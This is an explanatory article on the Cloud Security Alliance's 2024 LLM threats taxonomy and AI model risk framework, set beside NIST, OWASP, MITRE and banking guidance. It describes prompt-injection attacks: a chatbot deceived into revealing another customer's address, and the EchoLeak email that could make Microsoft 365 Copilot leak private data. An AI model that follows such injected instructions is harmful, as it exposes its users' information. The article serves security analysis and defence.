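# The Cloud Security Alliance's Large Language Model Threats Taxonomy and AI Model Risk Management Framework

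## The Cloud Security Alliance and its AI work before June 2024

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, published the *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* and the *AI Model Risk Management Framework* in June and July 2024. An LLM is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. The taxonomy defines terms for the parts of a service built on an LLM, the stages of the service's life, the threats to it and the kinds of loss they can cause. The *AI Model Risk Management Framework* (the model risk paper, for short) proposes a set of documents for applying a banking practice to AI models. Neither paper is an auditable standard, but the taxonomy was groundwork for one. CSA began by defining terms because of how it already worked in cloud computing.

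### Controls, questions and a public registry

A company that uses cloud computing rents storage and computing power from a provider, so it needs some way to judge whether the provider looks after the machines that hold its data. The Cloud Security Alliance (2009) announced its formation on 31 March 2009 and planned a formal launch for April at the RSA Conference, a security industry event in San Francisco. Its co-founders included Jim Reavis and Dave Cullinane, then eBay's chief information security officer, and its charter companies were the security firms PGP, Qualys and Zscaler. Its first white paper advised both cloud customers and providers.

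Cloud providers and their customers both still belong to the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). TechTarget's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)* lists one corporate membership for firms that sell solutions, another for enterprises that use the cloud, and a free membership for individuals. It counts 400 corporate and 90,000 individual members. An early CSA prospectus set the corporate fee at $10,000 a year and gave CSA's US tax status as 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations rather than charities. Volunteers in working groups write most of the research, so providers help write the requirements that their customers will later hold them to. CSA is an industry body, not a regulator, so this arrangement is ordinary, and it brings in people who know the systems.

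The Cloud Security Alliance's central product is the *Cloud Controls Matrix*, a list of controls. A control is a measure or requirement meant to reduce a risk, stated so that an auditor can check it. The *Cloud Controls Matrix* in force in 2024 had 197 controls in 17 domains, ranging from encryption and datacenter security to human resources. Version 4.1, of January 2026, has 207, according to *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026). The matrix also indicates whether the provider or the customer should put a given control in place.

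A companion questionnaire, the CAIQ, turns the controls into yes-or-no questions. For example, if a control requires a provider to withdraw an employee's access when that employee leaves, the provider answers whether it does so. According to Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation*, a cloud provider's own account of the scheme, there are more than 250 questions. A provider can answer them once for all prospective customers instead of filling in a new form for each.

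The answers go into a public registry under a programme named STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk). STAR has two levels, which deserve very different amounts of trust because providers assess themselves at Level 1, while an outside auditor assesses them at Level 2. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluate the Security of Your Cloud Service Provider* (2024) describes two main forms of Level 2 assessment. STAR Certification combines the matrix with an audit against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. STAR Attestation combines it with SOC 2, a type of report that accountants prepare on a service company's controls.

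All of this depends on the provider, the customer and the auditor reading each control in the same way. An AI version of the questionnaire might include the question "Do you protect training data against tampering?" A firm that bought a finished model and adjusted it with a few thousand examples of its own could truthfully answer yes about those examples. Its customer might think the answer covers the much larger body of text on which the original developer trained the model, which the firm has never handled. The "yes" in the registry would then be true, but it wouldn't tell the customer whether that text was protected.

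The Cloud Security Alliance says STAR creates a "common language" between providers and consumers, but in 2024 it had no such language for LLMs. *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions to help the working groups that were evaluating AI risks and drafting controls. The catalogue of controls, the AI Controls Matrix, followed in July 2025.

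### The AI Safety Initiative

CSA ran its AI work through its AI Safety Initiative. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) appointed Caleb Sima, a security industry veteran, to chair it in July 2023. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) publicly launched the initiative on 12 December 2023 and named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. Experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also took part. CSA counted more than 1,500 expert participants, the most for any initiative in its history. CSA promised free guidelines, tools and templates for organisations of any size, initially for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

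CSA's planned control framework was a cybersecurity document for dealings between businesses, so the word "safety" in the initiative's name can mislead. Burke and colleagues explain that the framework would cover safety, privacy, transparency and explainability only as far as they relate to cybersecurity. Questions about what very capable AI systems might do of their own accord were mostly outside its scope, although the launch announcement mentioned preparing for much more powerful systems.

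Four working groups had begun meeting by the launch: AI Technology and Risk, AI Governance and Compliance, AI Controls, and AI Organizational Responsibilities. The AI Controls group wrote the taxonomy, with Siah Burke, Marco Capotondi, Daniele Catteddu and Ken Huang as lead authors. The group appears under three slightly different names in the taxonomy's opening pages. The model risk paper came from the AI Technology and Risk group, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's page for that paper.

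The groups overlapped. Vani Mittal, whom the Cloud Security Alliance names as a lead author of the model risk paper, also reviewed the taxonomy. A footnote in the taxonomy cites the model risk paper for details of model cards, the short documents that describe a model's purpose, data and limits. The reviewers also included Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, and Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind. Both sit on the initiative's executive council, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative*.

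### The security terms, with one chatbot

An online shop might have a customer service chatbot that uses an LLM to write its replies. The LLM can read the shop's returns policy and call a small program that looks up orders.

An *asset* is anything in the service that needs protection, including the order records, the policy document and the model. A *threat* is something that could go wrong and harm an asset, such as a stranger obtaining a customer's home address. A *weakness* is a type of flaw that many systems share. A well-known weakness of LLMs is that they take in their operator's instructions and the user's words as a single stream of text and cannot reliably keep the two apart. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a particular system that somebody can exploit. This shop's lookup program has one, because it returns any order the model requests without checking who is logged in.

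An *attack* is the deliberate use of a vulnerability. For example, a stranger opens the chat, claims to work for the delivery department and asks about someone else's order number. The model accepts the claim, the lookup program returns the record, and the stranger gets the address. A suitable control would require the lookup program to return only orders that belong to the logged-in account, and an auditor could test it in minutes with two dummy accounts. This control removes the vulnerability but not the underlying weakness, because the model can still be deceived even though deceiving it no longer gives access to other people's order records.

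Security people sort the resulting losses into three types, called the "triad". *Confidentiality* fails when information reaches someone who should not have it, as with the address. *Integrity* fails when someone changes information or a system without permission. For example, an intruder might edit the policy document, and the chatbot would start promising refunds that the shop never offered. *Availability* fails when people who need the service can't use it, perhaps because someone has flooded it with long requests.

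In practice people use these words loosely, especially "threat", which some use to mean the attacker and others the method or the harmful event. Anyone writing a vocabulary for AI has to choose one of these meanings.

### What other vocabularies listed

Three well-known vocabularies were available by early 2024, each listing a different kind of thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its report AI 100-2, which classifies *attacks* on machine learning systems. It sorts them by features such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities and the stage of learning at which they occur, and pairs them with possible defences. Burke and colleagues name it as their main inspiration.

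OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the most common security risks in web applications, published a Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023. Its entries are mostly vulnerabilities and risks for developers to look for, such as prompt injection (using text to make a model ignore its instructions) and insecure plug-in design. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacker behaviour. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's tactical aim, from reconnaissance to final impact, and includes case studies of real incidents and research exercises.

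All three documents would cover the theft of the address. The NIST report would class the stranger's message as a prompt injection attack. A developer using the OWASP list would find two faults, the injection and the overly trusting lookup program. An analyst using ATLAS would record a technique and where it fits in the stranger's sequence of moves. These descriptions are compatible but serve people with different jobs. CSA wanted to build a catalogue of requirements that a provider could answer yes or no to, which none of the three provided.

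### Model risk, from the banks

A chatbot can do harm without being attacked, for example by telling a customer that returns are free for ninety days when the policy allows thirty. Banks have dealt with similar problems for decades, because they lend, set prices and set aside capital based on calculations that can be wrong. They call their remedy model risk management, the practice of finding, assessing and limiting the harm that faulty or misused models can do.

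Its standard text in the United States was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter issued in April 2011 and known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs.

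The definition covers two causes of model risk. A model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default on a mortgage may contain an error, such as a bad formula or unrepresentative data. Or it may be sound for salaried borrowers, but the bank may use it on self-employed borrowers, for whom nobody tested it. The longer attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), stresses that an accurate model can still carry high risk if people misapply it. It also says banks should consider their models together, since several may rely on the same assumption. If every model in a bank takes its house prices from one forecast, an error in that forecast will affect them all.

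The remedy begins with what the agencies called "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by informed, objective people who have the incentive to speak up, the competence to find a model's faults and enough influence to get it changed. The agencies said a model's own users make poor critics because they seldom question a result that favours them.

In formal validation, reviewers assess whether a model's design is conceptually sound, monitor whether products, customers and markets still match its assumptions, and compare its outputs with actual results, such as predicted defaults with real ones. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, an inventory of all models, and documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works and where it fails. It also called for the validation of models bought from vendors. The agencies wrote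 that model risk cannot be eliminated even with these measures, so banks should also limit how they use their models.

Much of this suits an LLM well, especially the attention to misuse and documentation, but some of it fits badly. The 2011 definition requires quantitative output, and a chatbot produces prose. A forecast of loan default can be checked once the loan is repaid or goes bad, whereas most chatbot replies have no later event to compare them with.

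SR 11-7 was in force when CSA published the model risk paper in July 2024. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but its tone is lighter. The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. They define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, while the 2011 text also listed damage to reputation. Reviews were yearly, but their timing now depends on the model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failure to follow it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism.

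They also put generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce answers) out of scope, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The banking rulebook from which CSA had borrowed its method for AI models thus came to exclude the models that most interested CSA. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

The OCC (2026) closed part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework aimed chiefly at generative and agentic systems. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, in line with a recent executive order. Model risk management is one of its sixteen components, which also include privacy, cybersecurity and vendor risk. The OCC suggests that banks rank a system by the consequences of failure, its authority to act and the degree of human oversight, not by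 its technical sophistication. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks and treats the older model risk principles as instructive for such systems, with adjustments for models whose answers vary from one run to the next and whose vendors keep updating them.

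## June 2024: the taxonomy of threats to large language models

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published the *CSA Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* on 10 June 2024. On the download page, CSA described the taxonomy's aim as aligning the industry on terms for LLM risks and threats. Burke and colleagues also wrote it for CSA's own AI Controls and AI Technology and Risk working groups.

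The four lead authors had help from 28 contributors. They reviewed the literature and discussed the terms in meetings of the group's members and co-chairs, and they say a strong consensus emerged. They do not report trying the terms on real incidents or checking whether two people would label the same incident the same way.

The paper has four parts, on assets, the lifecycle, impacts and threats. Although "threats" is in the title, the impacts and threats parts together take up only three pages, compared with eight for assets and eleven for the lifecycle.

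### Five groups of assets

The *data* group has ten members, including the text on which developers train and test a model. It also includes logs of what users typed and what the model answered, which are easier to overlook. An online shop that guards its order records carefully could still leak addresses through its chatbot's logs. The group also covers data for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the service looks up relevant documents, such as the shop's returns policy, and gives them to the model before it answers.

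Two of the labels could mislead a newcomer. "Input data" means the operator's standing instructions to the model, usually called the system prompt, while a customer's questions count as "user session data". The taxonomy lists the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its answers, under data rather than model. A thief who copies the weights has more or less taken the model, so a company that built its inventory this way would list the most valuable part of the model separately from the model itself.

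The *LLM-Ops cloud environment* is the computing infrastructure the service runs on, with separate entries for storing training data, training the model, running it and hosting applications. The list also includes "continuous monitoring", more an activity than a thing to protect. The *model* group contains foundation models (large general-purpose models), fine-tuned models (foundation models adapted with further examples), models for a single field such as medicine, and model cards. Its remaining entry, "Open Source vs. Closed Source Models", is a distinction between models.

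*Orchestrated services* are the software around the model. They include caches that store frequent answers, gateways that filter what goes in and out, plug-ins such as the shop's order lookup program, and "LLM general agents" that plan and call functions. *AI applications* are what the user sees, in this case the shop's chat window. This is the only group without a list of members, and most of its text is about why applications matter.

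Some of the assets are documents about other assets. A *data card* records a dataset's origin, owner, sensitivity and the rules that apply to it. An *AI application card* lists an application's models, datasets, uses and owners, and can link to the model cards and data cards. If the shop discovers that chat transcripts it used for fine-tuning contain customers' medical details, it could follow these links backwards from the dataset to find every application it has to fix, provided the cards are up to date.

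Burke and colleagues refer readers to "the RACI model in the next section" for the kinds of owner an application card should name. A RACI matrix is a table that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. In the introduction to the assets, they also promise a matrix, but the paper doesn't contain one. A matrix would have been useful because customers of an AI service often can't tell which company looks after what. For example, Burke and colleagues list both original training data and fine-tuning data as assets but don't assign either to anyone.

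### Six phases

Burke and colleagues' lifecycle draws on ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on AI system lifecycles, and on reviews from bodies such as the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

In *preparation*, a team collects and cleans data and arranges computing power and staff. It should also keep a chain of custody, a record of who handled the data at each step, so that nobody can tamper with the data unnoticed. In *development*, the team designs and trains a model or adapts an existing one. *Evaluation/validation* covers measuring accuracy, testing for bias and red teaming, in which people try to make the model fail. In *deployment*, the team connects the model to users, documents and plug-ins, and adds filters. During *delivery*, the long period of running the service, the team responds to incidents, applies security updates and retrains the model. In *service retirement*,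 the operator archives what it must keep, deletes personal data and disposes of the model, if necessary by shredding the disks.

The first two phases suit a company that builds models better than one that rents them. The preparation phase covers choosing processors and hiring linguists, which a company renting a chatbot will not do.

The boundaries between phases are also loose. Guardrails, the limits on what a model may take in or produce, appear under development in the overview and under deployment in the detailed text. Monitoring for a decline in performance appears under evaluation, as "re-evaluation", and again under delivery. The decline can come from *data drift*, in which the inputs change, for example when customers start asking about a new range of products, or from *model drift*, in which the right answer to the same input changes, as it would if the shop cut its returns period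 from thirty days to fourteen. If the chatbot still gives the period as thirty days, one analyst could reasonably assign the fault to evaluation and another to delivery.

### Three impacts and nine threats

The taxonomy's impact categories are the standard security triad, slightly adapted for LLMs. Loss of confidentiality includes exposure of the model itself, loss of integrity includes malicious or accidental corruption of its outputs, and loss of availability includes excessive billing and use of computing resources.

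The table below lists the nine threat categories. Its last column shows what kind of thing each definition describes and is not part of the taxonomy.

| Threat category | Definition, in short | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Model manipulation | Attempts to evade detection or make the model give inaccurate or misleading results, including by direct or indirect prompt injection | Attack |
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of training data, either malicious or through errors and biases in the original data | Attack or accident |
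| Sensitive data disclosure | Unauthorised access to, or exposure or leakage of, sensitive information in the service | Outcome |
| Model theft | Unauthorised access to the model, or replication of it, by malicious actors | Attack |
| Model failure/malfunctioning | Software bugs, hardware failures, hallucinations (confident false statements) and operational errors | Accident |
| Insecure supply chain | Vulnerabilities from third-party components, dependencies or services | Vulnerability |
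| Insecure apps/plugins | Vulnerabilities in plug-ins, function calls or extensions that interact with the service | Vulnerability |
| Denial of service | Disruption of the service with a flood of requests or malicious traffic | Attack |
| Loss of governance/compliance | Failure to meet laws, industry standards or internal policies | Outcome |

A list of household dangers organised this way would have separate entries for burglars, unlocked windows and missing jewellery, and a single break-in would belong under all three. This overlap is acceptable in a checklist, since a householder should think about all three, but it makes incidents harder to sort or count.

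After the list, Burke and colleagues add that controls require distinguishing weaknesses from vulnerabilities, and they draw the distinction much as security people usually do. Their examples of weaknesses include an LLM's reliance on statistical patterns, which can leave it unable to spot a subtly hostile input, while their examples of vulnerabilities include coding errors and misconfigurations. But they blur the terms by also listing "vulnerabilities in model architectures" among the weaknesses. They then mention distinguishing weaknesses, vulnerabilities and attacks, but never define an attack.

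### One incident, many labels

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a user's email, shows how the parts work together. The firm Aim Security disclosed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in June 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. By sending a single email, an attacker could have made Copilot pass on private information from the user's earlier chats without the user clicking on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Security called it indirect prompt injection, meaning that the hostile instructions reach the model in material it reads and not from its user. In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) conclude that prompt injection is a practical and severe class of vulnerability in working AI products. Microsoft fixed the flaw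 on its own servers and said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

The weakness here, as in the shop's chatbot, is the confusion of instructions with other text, and it remained after Microsoft's fix. The vulnerability was the particular gap in Copilot, and the attack would have been sending the email.

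The tags below are illustrative and do not come from CSA. The main *asset* at risk was user session data, but the email entered as RAG data and the private information left through the model's output, so the tag could also be RAG data, model output or the application itself. The *phase* is delivery if the tag records when the harm would have occurred, or deployment if it records where the fault lay, because Burke and colleagues place the connection to outside documents and the filtering of inputs in deployment. The *impact* is loss of confidentiality.

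The *threat* is the hardest to settle. Model manipulation fits, since its definition includes indirect prompt injection. Sensitive data disclosure fits just as well, because private data would have leaked. An analyst could add insecure apps/plugins because Copilot is connected to the mailbox. Insecure supply chain also applies for a company that buys Copilot from Microsoft, since the flaw came in through a third-party service. Four of the nine categories therefore apply, and the taxonomy has no rule for choosing among them or naming one as primary.

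Giving an incident several labels does no harm if the purpose is to find relevant controls. A company should both filter what Copilot reads and restrict what it can reach, and the different labels lead to different controls. But if two companies reported their incidents by category, one might show a rise in manipulation and the other a rise in disclosure after identical incidents.

Older vocabularies don't produce perfect agreement either. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces two severity scores for EchoLeak on the same ten-point scale, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores include a high effect on confidentiality and none on availability. Microsoft also saw a low effect on integrity and judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, while the US score includes neither. The label for the underlying weakness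 changed too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it as command injection, and the later GCVE record uses a broader class of injection. The scoring scheme has a fixed field for each judgement, so anyone can see where the two scorers disagreed, whereas two analysts who disagreed over CSA's threat categories would have no such record to compare.

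### Words with more than one meaning

Burke and colleagues' definition of data poisoning is a problem because it includes innocent errors and biases in the original data. Their sentence on this is garbled, with attackers "intentionally injecting" data points that are "unintentional", but they go on to treat both cases as poisoning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST report they name as their main inspiration, poisoning requires an adversary who inserts or modifies training samples. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) suggest a simple defence in that report: the publisher of a dataset also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. This can expose a tampered file but not a dataset that was biased from the start, because the fingerprint will still match. A provider that only checks fingerprints has therefore addressed data poisoning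 as NIST defines it, but only half of what CSA's definition covers.

The entry for model theft begins "Model Theft (distillation)", as if the two were the same. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, which is not theft. Models can also be stolen without distillation, for example by copying the weights from a discarded disk. The taxonomy's own advice on destroying disks at retirement is a precaution against that kind of theft.

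The taxonomy uses "prompt injection" in two opposite senses. In the threat list it is an attack, which the security gateways listed among the assets are partly meant to filter out. In the deployment phase, however, Burke and colleagues advise developers to explore "techniques for injecting prompts or instructions" that guide the model or keep its outputs safe. They evidently mean the system prompt, which they also call "input data".

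The Large Language Model Threats Taxonomy also credits the NIST report to "Barrett et al." in the main text. Barrett and colleagues wrote a different document, a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley. The error is minor because the reference list has the right authors, but a reader who follows the in-text citation will find the wrong work.

A larger gap is that the taxonomy does not connect its four parts. A single table could have shown, for instance, that malicious data poisoning targets training data during preparation and damages integrity. Readers have to work out such links themselves, as with EchoLeak, and may reach different conclusions.

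The missing links and overlapping categories can fairly be read as unfinished work. Burke and colleagues call both the impacts and the threats an "initial list", and they wrote mainly to align two working groups that could revise the terms as they went. Nobody had to pass an audit against the taxonomy. This defense is weaker for "prompt injection" and "data poisoning", since a first draft of a shared vocabulary can leave terms out but should not give one term two meanings. CSA also offered the document to the whole industry, and readers outside the working groups could not ask what the terms meant.

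### Impacts compared with attackers' goals

NIST's report has categories that closely resemble CSA's three impacts, but NIST's categories describe an attacker's goals. The first version has 2023 in its title but came out in January 2024, and NIST revised it in March 2025.

| CSA impact category | Attacker's goal, NIST 2023 edition | Attacker's goal, NIST 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Privacy compromise | Privacy compromise |
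| Loss of integrity | Integrity violation | Integrity violation |
| Loss of availability | Availability breakdown | Availability breakdown |
| None | Abuse violation (generative AI only) | Misuse enablement (generative AI only) |

Burke and colleagues noticed that the match was incomplete. They write that the triad "could be expanded" to include "Abuse/Misuse" and "Loss of Privacy", citing the NIST report for both, but they don't adopt either one.

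The citation supports only one of them. In the 2023 edition, privacy compromise replaces confidentiality in the triad. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) explains that "confidentiality" is more usual in traditional security, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to use "privacy" for both the theft of information about a model and the exposure of its training data. If CSA had added loss of privacy on NIST's authority, a leaked home address would have counted as a loss of both confidentiality and privacy. A separate privacy category might still be useful for other reasons. For example, a shop that trained an advertising model on its customers' chats without their permission would have invaded their privacy even if no outsider saw the chats.

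The taxonomy has no impact category for abuse. If someone persuades the shop's chatbot to write malicious software, no secret leaks, the shop's data is unchanged and other customers can still use the service. The output also is not "incorrect or misleading", the result that CSA associates with a loss of integrity, because the software may work perfectly. Burke and colleagues were aware of the danger, since their deployment advice includes limits on misuse such as phishing emails.

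NIST's definition has since narrowed. In the 2023 edition, abuse meant turning a system from its intended use to the attacker's purposes, such as spreading hate speech. In the 2025 edition, misuse enablement means deliberately getting around the system owner's technical restrictions. Using an unrestricted model to produce spam fits the first definition but not the second.

The 2025 edition also links categories in a way that CSA's paper does not. In an index, Vassilev and colleagues number each type of attack and list it under every goal it can serve. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, so an analyst would record EchoLeak's method as indirect prompt injection and, separately, its result as privacy compromise.

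NIST's taxonomy is tidy partly because both editions exclude faults that arise without an attacker, such as design flaws and inaccuracy. CSA could hardly exclude them from a vocabulary for auditors, because a customer who loses money to a faulty chatbot may not care whether anyone caused the fault deliberately. For example, a chatbot that invents a ninety-day returns period falls under "model failure/malfunctioning" in CSA's taxonomy but has no category in NIST's.

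## July 2024: the framework for managing AI model risk

The Cloud Security Alliance published *AI Model Risk Management Framework* on 23 July 2024, six weeks after the taxonomy. The paper is largely about faults that can occur without an attacker, such as a chatbot inventing a ninety-day returns period. Maria Schwenger and Vani Mittal, the lead authors, wrote for engineers, auditors, executives and public relations staff. They left out roles and ownership, and in the scope note of the Chinese edition, *AI 模型风险管理框架* (Schwenger and Mittal, 2025), they refer readers to a separate CSA paper on those topics.

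### Five sources of model risk

Schwenger and Mittal name five common sources of risk for AI models in any industry:

- **Poor data.** A model that learned from loan records with too few high-risk borrowers may underestimate future defaults.
- **Poor design.** Linear regression, which fits a straight line, will mislead anyone who uses it to predict stock market volatility.
- **Faults in the best models.** Even leading vendors' models hallucinate, show bias and leak data.
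- **Errors in implementation.** A bank may connect a sound credit-scoring model badly to its loan system and refuse people unfairly. Prompt injection comes under this heading too.
- **A changing world.** A pandemic can alter shopping habits so much that a model can no longer predict which customers will leave.

The framework has no separate entry for using a sound model for the wrong purpose, one of the two causes of model risk in the banking guidance SR 11-7, although misuse comes up later under scenario planning. Much of the organisational advice also resembles banking practice. Companies should keep an inventory of their models, approve each one before deployment, monitor it and be able to undo changes. The part that did not come from banking is a set of four "pillars": model cards, data sheets, risk cards and scenario planning.

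### Model cards and data sheets

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each card to report performance for different groups of people as well as overall, since a good average can hide poor results for one group.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) asks for a model card that covers the model's purpose, training data, intended uses, performance, evaluation methods and known limitations, and how the developers looked for bias. The card can also include the environmental impact of training and the model's accuracy under simulated attack, but both are optional. Based on its own experience, CSA recommends including the attack figures, though it notes that model cards don't usually document adversarial training in detail. Not every model needs a card. A company might require one for any model that more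 than 100 people use, or that is in testing or production.

CSA acknowledges that the quality of a model card depends on the work of the person who fills it in, and that the card goes out of date when the model changes. It also notes that cards have no standard format, which makes models hard to compare, and that judgements about fairness are partly subjective. CSA recommends automating as much of the work as possible, but adds that developers will neglect the cards unless managers insist on them. It overstates what the cards can do when it says that they enable others to recreate the model, because a card only summarises the training data, and nobody could rebuild a large language model from a summary.

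Data sheets come from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that first circulated in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. Their data sheets record a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. Schwenger and Mittal cite the model cards paper but not this one.

The AI Model Risk Management Framework uses "data sheet" in two senses. In its overview, a data sheet describes a dataset. In the chapter on data sheets, it is "an in-depth technical description of an ML [machine learning] model", with fields that include the model's architecture, learning rate, training process and output format. In the main worked example, data sheets again describe datasets.

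If a customer asks a supplier for "the data sheet", the supplier could correctly send either document. The model version also repeats much of the model card, including purpose, training data, performance and limitations, so a company has to keep the two consistent. A company that rents a proprietary model will rarely know its learning rate or number of layers, and CSA acknowledges that much less information is available for such models.

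CSA overstates what the model version does when it says that the sheet shows how a model arrives at its outputs. Knowing that a neural network has eighty layers doesn't explain why it gave a particular answer. The sheet is still useful for simpler tasks, such as checking whether anyone has replaced the training data since the last review.

### Risk cards

In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), Leon Derczynski and colleagues proposed writing a separate card for each way a language model might cause harm. Each card describes the harm and the people it affects, and gives a sample prompt and output that demonstrate it. They also published a starter set of cards for others to reuse.

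The Cloud Security Alliance's version of a risk card has six fields: category, description, impact, severity (high, medium or low), likelihood and mitigation strategies. A card for an online shop's chatbot might describe the risk that the chatbot will invent returns periods. It might list angry customers and refunds as the impact, rate the severity medium and the likelihood high, and propose that the chatbot quote the returns policy word for word.

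CSA's own sample card, which concerns biased marketing text at an unnamed retail company, doesn't follow this structure. It has no severity or likelihood rating, and the commentary below it mentions a "High" potential impact but no likelihood. Without both ratings, a manager can't rank this risk against others, which is one of the main reasons for having the cards.

CSA admits that risk cards tend to cover a predefined set of problems and may miss problems specific to one model. They can also oversimplify, and they depend on the judgement of whoever assigns the ratings. CSA lists poor quantification as a limitation twice.

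### Nine steps of scenario planning

Scenario planning is much older than the other three pillars. The oil company Shell made it well known in business in the 1970s. The Cloud Security Alliance describes it as asking "what if" about good outcomes as well as bad ones, and sets out nine steps. The online shop could apply them to its chatbot like this:

1. Assemble a team. Developers and data scientists need to work with lawyers, security staff and people who use the chatbot.
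2. Define the scope, such as wrong answers about returns.
3. Prioritise the scenarios. The team might label each idea small, medium or large, both for the risk at stake and for the effort of planning.
4. Gather information from the model card, data sheets, risk cards and past incidents.
5. Develop the scenarios. In one, a customer with a faulty kettle asks for a refund and the chatbot promises ninety days.
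6. Evaluate how likely each scenario is and whom it would hurt, perhaps by putting the customer's question to the model.
7. Develop mitigations, such as showing the policy beside every answer about refunds.
8. Choose which mitigations to implement, since the shop may not be able to afford them all.
9. Document the results and share them with managers, developers and possibly users.

The team prioritises scenarios while they are still rough ideas, to choose which ones to develop in full. CSA warns that the evaluation step is especially likely to take longer than planned. It also says that the company's leaders should be comfortable with the risks of the scenarios the team sets aside.

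The results then go back into the documents. If the shop finds that its chatbot invents returns periods only when customers mention faulty goods, the team adds the kettle question and the bad answer to the risk card and lists the problem as a known limitation on the model card. Developers use both cards when they change the chatbot, and the team runs the exercise again. CSA also writes that the process refines the data sheets, "making the model resilient to the risk." Correcting the description of a dataset can't do that, so the claim makes sense only if "data sheet" means a specification from which engineers build the model.

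CSA acknowledges that a team will still miss risks its members can't imagine. It adds that the scenario exercises are expensive, that each scenario is a snapshot of a changing world, and that rare disasters are hard to quantify. It therefore also recommends continuous monitoring and the ability to shut a system down.

### The Socially Savvy example

The Cloud Security Alliance's main example is a fictional model named Socially Savvy, which scores social media posts, comments and messages by how likely they are to break the platform's rules. Human moderators review what it flags. According to its model card, dated 1 April 2024, the model was trained on a "massive dataset" of labelled posts, which its developers continually update. The card lists accuracy, precision and recall as performance metrics but gives no values for them.

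Two data sheets follow. One describes the published rules of platforms such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The other describes a billion words of text with notes on sarcasm, idiom and humour in different cultures. The only source listed for that text is the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains about a billion words, so it is unclear how much of the text could come from other cultures. Neither sheet covers the labelled posts, although the first risk card is about bias in the training data. CSA says these are only "two of the Data Sheets" for the model.

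The risk cards do have ratings:

| Risk card | What could go wrong | Impact | Likelihood | Proposed mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in training data | The model flags some groups or viewpoints disproportionately | High | Medium | Diverse data, bias detection, human oversight |
| Misinformation and nuance | The model confuses satire or sarcasm with misinformation | High | High | Training on context and style, human review, openness about limits |
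| Evolving language and hate speech | The model misses new or coded forms of hate speech | High | High | New training examples, detection of emerging patterns, human expertise |

A reader can't check these ratings against the model card. Suppose the platform receives a million posts a day, of which 10,000 break its rules. The model catches 9,000 of those and wrongly flags another 9,000 harmless posts. Its recall, the share of violations it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 50%. Its accuracy is 99%, because it classifies 990,000 posts correctly, but a model that flagged nothing would have the same accuracy.

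The ratings depend on different numbers. Recall would help a reader judge how often the model misses hate speech, and precision how often it flags harmless posts such as satire. Assessing bias requires comparing error rates between groups, which Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to show. Socially Savvy's card also lacks sections on limitations, evaluation methods and bias, all of which CSA had listed as key elements. CSA reasonably explains that its sample documents are brief summaries and that real ones would contain much more, but three invented percentages would have taken one line and shown readers how to get from a model card to a risk rating.

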